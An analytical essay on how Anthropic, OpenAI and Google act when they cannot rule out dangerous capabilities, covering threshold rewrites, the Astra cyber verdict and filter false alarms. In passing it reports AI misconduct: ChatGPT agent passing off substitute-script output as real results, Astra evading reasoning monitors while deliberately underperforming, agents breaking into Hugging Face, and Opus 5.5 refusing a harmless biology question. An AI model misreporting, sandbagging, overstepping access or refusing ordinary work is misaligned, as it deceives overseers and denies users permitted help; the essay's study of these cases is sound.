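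Anthropic no longer presumes, as a general rule, that a model has a capability it cannot rule out. Under the old policy, stricter safeguards applied if Anthropic could not determine that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic discusses in each Risk Report "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds", and an inconclusive answer has no fixed consequence. If the company doesn't believe that a model has crossed a threshold, the next set of plans doesn't apply.

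Some thresholds keep part of the earlier caution. One covers AI systems that might sabotage important work, and a system meets it once it is "plausible" that it could do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic has thus made the presumption part of that threshold's definition. The threshold for AI research covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, which proved important in November.

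The ASLs also have a smaller role. Anthropic uses them to describe its present safeguards and has stopped defining future ones because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest in mid-November.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

For chemical and biological weapons, the new policy has two thresholds. CB-1 covers the kind of help with known weapons that led to ASL-3 for Opus 4. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon whose effects would be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world.

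Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the model's system card, the company put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. The model had probably crossed CB-1, because it gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts time.

| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
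|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.1 | Judged to be reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

The verbs in the CB-1 column differ in meaning. When Anthropic says it treats a model as having a capability, it is presuming that the model has it. Anthropic wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, which reads like a finding, but it went back to "treat" for Opus 5.5. The safeguards are the same either way, so the company has little reason to settle whether it has ruled the capability in.

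The CB-2 column is harder to defend, especially for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but also that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Whether these judgments are consistent depends on the definition of the threshold, which had recently changed. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 26, 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist across the whole project. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but a model that significantly helps a well-resourced team sounds close to the old description and can still be well short of the new one.

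Anthropic had a respectable reason to change the threshold. Almost any good research assistant helps an expert team somewhat, so the old threshold could have applied to models that made little difference to whether a new weapon was possible. Rare expertise may be the bottleneck. Even so, a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should expect people to ask which models would have crossed the old one.

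Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, argues partly by comparison that the model had not reached CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the weapons tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. This reasoning is sound only if Anthropic was right to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, because any error in that judgement carries over to Opus 5.5.

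MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the decision depended mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. MCNAIR knew of no new automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced since the Opus 4.8 system card in May. Exercises with experts can reveal weaknesses that a quiz would miss, but they are slow and involve few people, which makes them hard to repeat with each new scaffold.

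By the November exercises for Mythos 5.2, the evidence had become mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main results. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. In both, most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it (13 of 16 in the first, 14 of 16 in the second). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

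A model can save a team weeks of work and still not give it a workable plan. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but he complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed that conclusion. Each model does a little better than the last, and he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch the important step in advance. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a feasibility score of 6, for example, would mean a model had reached CB-2, outsiders could at least see how far below that Mythos 5.2 was.

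Anthropic has safeguarded some models much as it would have if it had presumed they were past CB-2, although no rule required it to. If a model crosses that threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It released Opus 5.5 with what it calls expanded biological safeguards, the same ones it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the more heavily guarded versions of its Mythos models. It did so even though it concluded that none of these models had reached CB-2.

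### The AI-research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic could describe its biology threshold in terms of a person doing a task, but it has had to keep revising its definition of the threshold for AI research. A model would cross the current version if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which nobody thinks has happened. The threshold can also be crossed if all three of these conditions hold: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

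In Anthropic's example, baseline progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, multiplying computing power by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in April, after readers found the wording ambiguous, that this does not mean doubling researchers' productivity. The clarification mattered because the employees it surveyed about Opus 4.5 had already put their own productivity gain at about 100 percent. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

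Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic then let METR check the claim using private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed".

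Outsiders can't do much to resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the acceleration would make the risks worse.

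On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could not say even this with confidence. He cited an estimate of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the estimates were 2 or higher.

The central estimate is 6 percent below the threshold, and the threshold is well inside the interval, so the estimate is not "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic would have had to treat this model as having crossed the threshold under the wording it applied to Opus 4, but the current wording allowed it to publish the uncertainty and leave the verdict at "not met".

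The next day, Anthropic reported in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". As Zinner points out, the card was about one model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research, so both could be true. But Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

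Acting on a forecast makes sense here because Anthropic would respond too late if it waited for proof. Benchmarks record research that has already happened, and Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of plans. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of the models' alignment, and better internal searches for jailbreaks. It must now also get outside review of Risk Reports that are heavily redacted. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down until the plans are complete, unless one of the conditions concerning competitors applies. In the filing, Anthropic said it was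 still "evaluating the implications".

### Candour or retreat?

The case for the rewrite is that the old rule had started to distort the verdicts. If crossing a threshold means a company must either build safeguards it can't build or pause while its rivals continue, it has a strong reason to find that no model has crossed. The Opus 4.6 survey is an example of the kind of evidence such a finding can rest on. With less depending on the verdict, Anthropic could admit that Mythos 5 would significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed, and could announce in November that it had met the AI-research threshold. Either statement would have had much more serious consequences for the company under version 2.2, and it might have found reasons not to make it.

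Critics reply that the commitments were meant to be burdensome. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. Calvin includes the rewrite in a list of complaints about the company because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with his own list, which included very strict biological filtering and the delay of Mythos. Those are real sacrifices, and they support the view that the company is still willing to be cautious. They don't answer the complaint about commitments, because Anthropic was free not to make them.

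The old rule also worked best where it was easiest to follow. Anthropic says that it put ASL-3 in place on its own at reasonable cost, and that the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers. That experience did not force Anthropic to drop the presumption for the next weapons threshold, where it mostly plans to use wider filters of the same kind. The argument that the necessary safeguards are impossible applies to AI research and to security against the most capable states. Anthropic could have kept a binding default for the dangers it knew how to guard against and given it up only for the others.

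For the most part, Anthropic still applies extra safeguards when it cannot rule a capability out, but it no longer commits to doing so. It expanded the biological safeguards on Opus 5.5, for example. Anthropic says it will either keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes, and that it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. If it decided the wider filters were unnecessary, it could remove them without first showing that its models were far below CB-2.

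## What happened when OpenAI and Google could not rule a capability out?

OpenAI first presumed a dangerous capability in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. It has since done so in a second domain and at a higher level. In one case, it later concluded that the model did have the capability. Google has mostly reported early warnings, which do not amount to treating a model as dangerous.

### What High and Critical trigger

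OpenAI sets High and Critical capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly adds to an existing route to severe harm. A Critical model could open a new route with no real precedent.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected systems or the search for flaws that attackers can use. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many "hardened" (especially well-protected) systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

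OpenAI has to secure a High model during development and add safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model on a large scale inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protections, but it has to announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

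To decide on a model's level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then reviews the results. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. None of these outcomes covers a model whose capability is still undetermined after that research. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but Anthropic's 2025 rule was stricter because it required the safeguards themselves. When OpenAI has presumed a capability, it has done so more as a practice than because its written rules required it.

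### ChatGPT agent and biology

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High capability anyway.

OpenAI did this because it thought that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together carry a model over the High threshold. Earlier models had already been close to it, and the agent was a little better.

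The test results were mixed. With its refusals removed, the agent was the best of the tested models at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, but it still scored below the median expert's 42 percent. It did no better than earlier models on a virology test where even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the average human score, so passing that test revealed little about the new system.

The nonprofit SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required combining many sources. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But when the agent couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results.

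OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to especially help graduate students with laboratory experience, and thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months. This is good evidence that the agent sped up research, but much weaker evidence about whether a novice would succeed in the lab.

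Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. An online critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its security met the High standard, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it. Users notice when a filter blocks them, but they have no similar way to check how well a company protects its weights.

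### Fourteen months later, still a presumption

OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology for the same stated reason, and it has continued to do so with later models. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model up to then. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was still treating the model as High as a precaution, based on four tests of laboratory knowledge.

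| Test | Warning score (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the warning score, but Astra passed the third test only when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This scoring is cautious, but it may make a model that refuses many questions look more knowledgeable than it is.

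OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and it may retire them. That would leave two tests, with Astra above the line on one and below it on the other. More written questions are unlikely to settle the matter, but OpenAI says further laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

OpenAI was more confident that Astra fell short of Critical in biology. Even versions of Astra without refusals scored below the warning threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for biological design. However, three of the tests were new, and OpenAI called their thresholds preliminary. It had set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

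### Cybersecurity: first a plan, then a presumption

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites scores on capture-the-flag challenges rising from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main driver was how long models could work without help. He added that defenders would catch the resulting brute-force attacks fairly easily.

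OpenAI used this presumption only for planning. It still placed GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, below High, while predicting that its models would soon cross that threshold. Preparing early meant safeguards could be ready when a model's results became ambiguous.

That happened with the next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test and set a "canary" threshold for each. A model that failed any test was probably below High, but one that passed them all might still be below High, because the tests were easier than real attacks. For instance, the practice networks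 had no defenders who could interrupt the model.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out High capability and treated the model as High. The tests could rule out High capability but could not confirm it, and OpenAI presumed High capability when they did not rule it out.

The results were uneven:

- **Practice networks.** GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.
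- **Consistency.** OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the test for this skill, the new model scored 90 percent and the old one 87. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance.
- **Capture-the-flag challenges.** The two models performed about equally well.

The security company Irregular found in its own tests that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a suite of long, realistic attack scenarios. A company that presumed safety could have cited that result to rate the model below High.

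Along with refusal training, OpenAI monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made the presumption of high capability sound like a finding. He wrote that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence of this, as Fortune (2026) reported.

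OpenAI has since placed more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. That doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level in February, because the earlier model may have lacked capabilities that the later ones have. OpenAI has little reason to go back and check.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert judgement and internal tests from the previous few days. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

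OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it.

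Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI applied the same default on a much smaller scale to top-priority alerts from the monitors. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't.

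The presumption caused only part of the delay. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response, including some of Astra's. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28 while it set higher safety and security standards. The company would probably have lost much of that time even without the uncertainty about Astra.

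OpenAI also did not halt all work. On August 7 the model was only possibly Critical, and work that met the new requirements could continue. This was a reasonable compromise if those requirements were strong enough for a Critical model. If they weren't, OpenAI was presuming the capability without accepting the most burdensome consequence, a complete halt. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it still described a revision as future work.

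### The evidence that changed the verdict

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card describe the additional evidence.

One benchmark measured whether a model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but it may have relied partly on memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had set and succeeded by recalling a different, published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

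The most telling evidence came from a laboratory test on real software. OpenAI gave Astra source code and standard research tools and asked it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours.

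These tests matched the definition of Critical much more closely than the earlier benchmarks did. The browser test involved attacking a browser, so it didn't rely on a practice exercise as a proxy.

Results from outside testing were strong but less decisive. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved nine out of ten attack scenarios at least once in a suite where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

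This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own findings. Elicitation may partly explain the difference, since OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 copies working as assistants, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. The choice of targets may also matter. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described success against two, so the verdict still involved some judgement, though the evidence was much firmer than for any of the company's earlier presumptions.

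### Release at the Critical level

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the verdict and less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's rule allows it to release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, although Axios had described Critical in December as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The full argument that these measures were sufficient is in an internal report, and only a summary is public.

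OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at hiding what it is doing from monitors that read its written reasoning. In one experiment, researchers told the model to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to avoid detection. The monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in its real tests. But the result weakens any verdict that depends on low scores, including OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement.

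By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Google's early warnings

Google's framework has an alert threshold below each critical level, so its uncertain cases differ from OpenAI's. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind intended to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. In August 2025, it reviewed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning, because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models.

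According to The Decoder's summary of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model may have reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That threshold sits below the critical level, at which a model could give significant help to people with few resources. Google was therefore unsure whether its model had reached even the alert threshold. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, which meant presuming that it had reached the dangerous level itself.

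The practical difference may be smaller than the difference in labels. Google DeepMind (2025) said in September that it applies safety and security measures before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. This is cautious, but if some protections are already in place before an alert, outsiders can't easily tell which ones Google added because of it.

A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity. Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level and kept its mitigations active, according to ConductAtlas. GPT-5.3-Codex had also passed tests meant as early signs of danger, but OpenAI treated it as High. The models, tests and thresholds all differ, so the different responses don't show that either company was wrong. Google's approach has the advantage that, after an alert, it tries to determine whether the model has reached the critical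 level. But for outsiders to trust a finding that it hasn't, they need to know what evidence Google gathered between the alert and the decision.

### One confirmation and several open cases

The table includes Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 for comparison.

| Model | Domain | Evidence at the time | Action | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biological weapons | Plans scored 2.5 times as high as the control group's, close to the 2.8 limit | ASL-3 safeguards | Unresolved |
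| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biology | Small gains over models already close to High | High safeguards | Unresolved |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Possibly at the alert threshold | Release under Google's policy of early mitigations | Left open at release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cybersecurity | Passes on all three warning tests | High safeguards | Unresolved, though OpenAI placed later models at High |
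| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Cybersecurity | At the alert threshold | Mitigations kept active | Below the critical level, in Google's judgement |
| Astra (August 2026) | Cybersecurity | Strong early results and expert judgement | Pause on work without stricter controls, and wider monitoring | Critical, in OpenAI's judgement |

In four of these cases (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra), the developer presumed that the model had reached a dangerous level. Only the Astra presumption has been resolved, which took OpenAI 25 days because it could safely test something very close to the real harm on a computer. The biology presumptions have lasted more than a year because laboratory trials with beginners take much longer.

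One confirmed case is very little evidence of how often such presumptions are right. If n settled presumptions include no false alarms, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of false alarms is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula used for a run of failed tests. With one case, that bound is 95 percent. If all four presumptions had been correct, it would still be about 53 percent. Companies would need 29 confirmations in a row to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one in ten presumptions is a false alarm.

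Even that calculation wrongly assumes that the cases are independent and that the settled ones are typical. OpenAI has carried its biology presumption from model to model on the basis of similar tests, so counting each release separately would mostly count the same judgement again. Settled cases will also tend to be confirmations. One or two successes at the dangerous task can confirm a presumption, but to refute it, testers have to rule the capability out, which they were initially unable to do.

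We also can't tell from the table how often companies miss a dangerous capability, because any miss would be among the models they cleared. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High partly because of its consistency score, which was only three points lower than its successor's. Nobody has since shown whether that rating was correct.

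## What do false alarms cost, and how often do they happen?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI presumed that their newest models could help a novice make a biological weapon. The best evidence on whether these presumptions were false alarms comes from a laboratory trial run that summer.

### A trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

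The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

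The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
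| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the main outcome was not statistically significant. The difference on growing cells was nearly significant (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The last row comes from an analysis the researchers added after seeing how few people had finished. It pools the three core tasks with a pipetting exercise and a measurement task, and gives an 85.5 percent probability that models help at least a little.

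People with models also got further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial was too small for its finding of "no significant difference" to prove Anthropic and OpenAI wrong, because far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the actual rates, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

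Suppose a developer thought there was a 30 percent chance that its model doubled a novice's odds and a 70 percent chance that it made no difference. A trial like this would miss a doubling 64 percent of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95 percent of the time if there were no effect. After a null result, the developer should lower its estimate to about 22 percent. If the worry had been a tripling, the estimate would fall to about 11 percent. Both figures are still far above the 0.5 percent cut-off for cheap filters in the earlier example.

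The trial makes very large effects unlikely, since both intervals in the table end at 2.62. But neither company had defined its threshold as a ratio of laboratory success rates, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 would have left open whether that was meaningful help. The trial is also more relevant to some presumptions than to others. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day but GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks, and ChatGPT agent isn't among the models listed. Participants switched freely between models, so there is no separate result for any of them.

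The trial is a poor guide to real attacks because some of its features overstate what attackers could do and others understate it. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than real ones. But they had only four hours of training in using models, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture, and nobody built them a scaffold. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, which is the estimate a developer needs when it presumes the highest plausible capability.

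The results are even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Models were already making a large difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models. Together, the two studies suggest that a novice's main obstacle in 2025 was the practical work. Better advice based on images or more reliable DNA design could have reduced that obstacle since then, but only another laboratory trial would show by how much.

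The 2025 biology presumptions now look somewhat more likely to have been false alarms than they did at the time, but nobody has shown that they were.

### Harmless questions that filters block

A false alarm about a model happens when the developer presumes a dangerous capability that the model lacks. This is different from a filter's mistake about a request. Filters block some harmless questions even when the model has the capability, but in a false alarm users put up with the same blocks and get almost no protection.

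Filters rarely interrupt the average user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters, which it said triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

For people who work in biology, the same filters were close to a ban, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, put 120 ordinary exam questions to Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's filters blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus answered all of them.

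| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between high-school biology and virology, but not the gap between biology and mathematics.

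These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because if 4 percent of sessions touch on biology and the filters stop every one of them, the average is still below 5 percent. Anthropic's figure also includes requests that the filters correctly stopped, so it isn't an error rate. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as an error rate and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the filters much more often in testing. According to SC Media, IBM's Valentina Palmiotti found that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to cybersecurity. Since seconds0 saw no blocks on computer-security exam questions, the cyber filter may respond more to practical tasks than to textbook knowledge.

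Benchmark results show the same lopsided pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the company Vals AI, which let Opus 4.8, an older model, answer the questions that Fable's filters blocked. When Vals counted the blocked questions as failures, Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, so the filters must have blocked at least 37 percent of those questions. Opus 4.8 answered many of them correctly, so the fallback made up for much of the loss on exam questions, but it helps less with research that needs the newer model.

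Some of these errors were temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that a retrained filter reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the question, by about 85 percent. Patients asking about laboratory results and students doing coursework benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

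False alarms can also return in new models. In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps remove human cells from patients' samples (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote a report that Quick, a molecular biologist, graded at 75 percent. Two Chinese open-weight models scored 85 percent, and one of their answers cost five cents.

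This was one harmless question with one grader, so it doesn't show that open models would be equally good at helping someone build a weapon. Still, it shows that blocked researchers can turn to open models. If they move to models without comparable filters or monitoring, Anthropic's filters prevent less harm, and Anthropic loses the chance to notice unusual behaviour.

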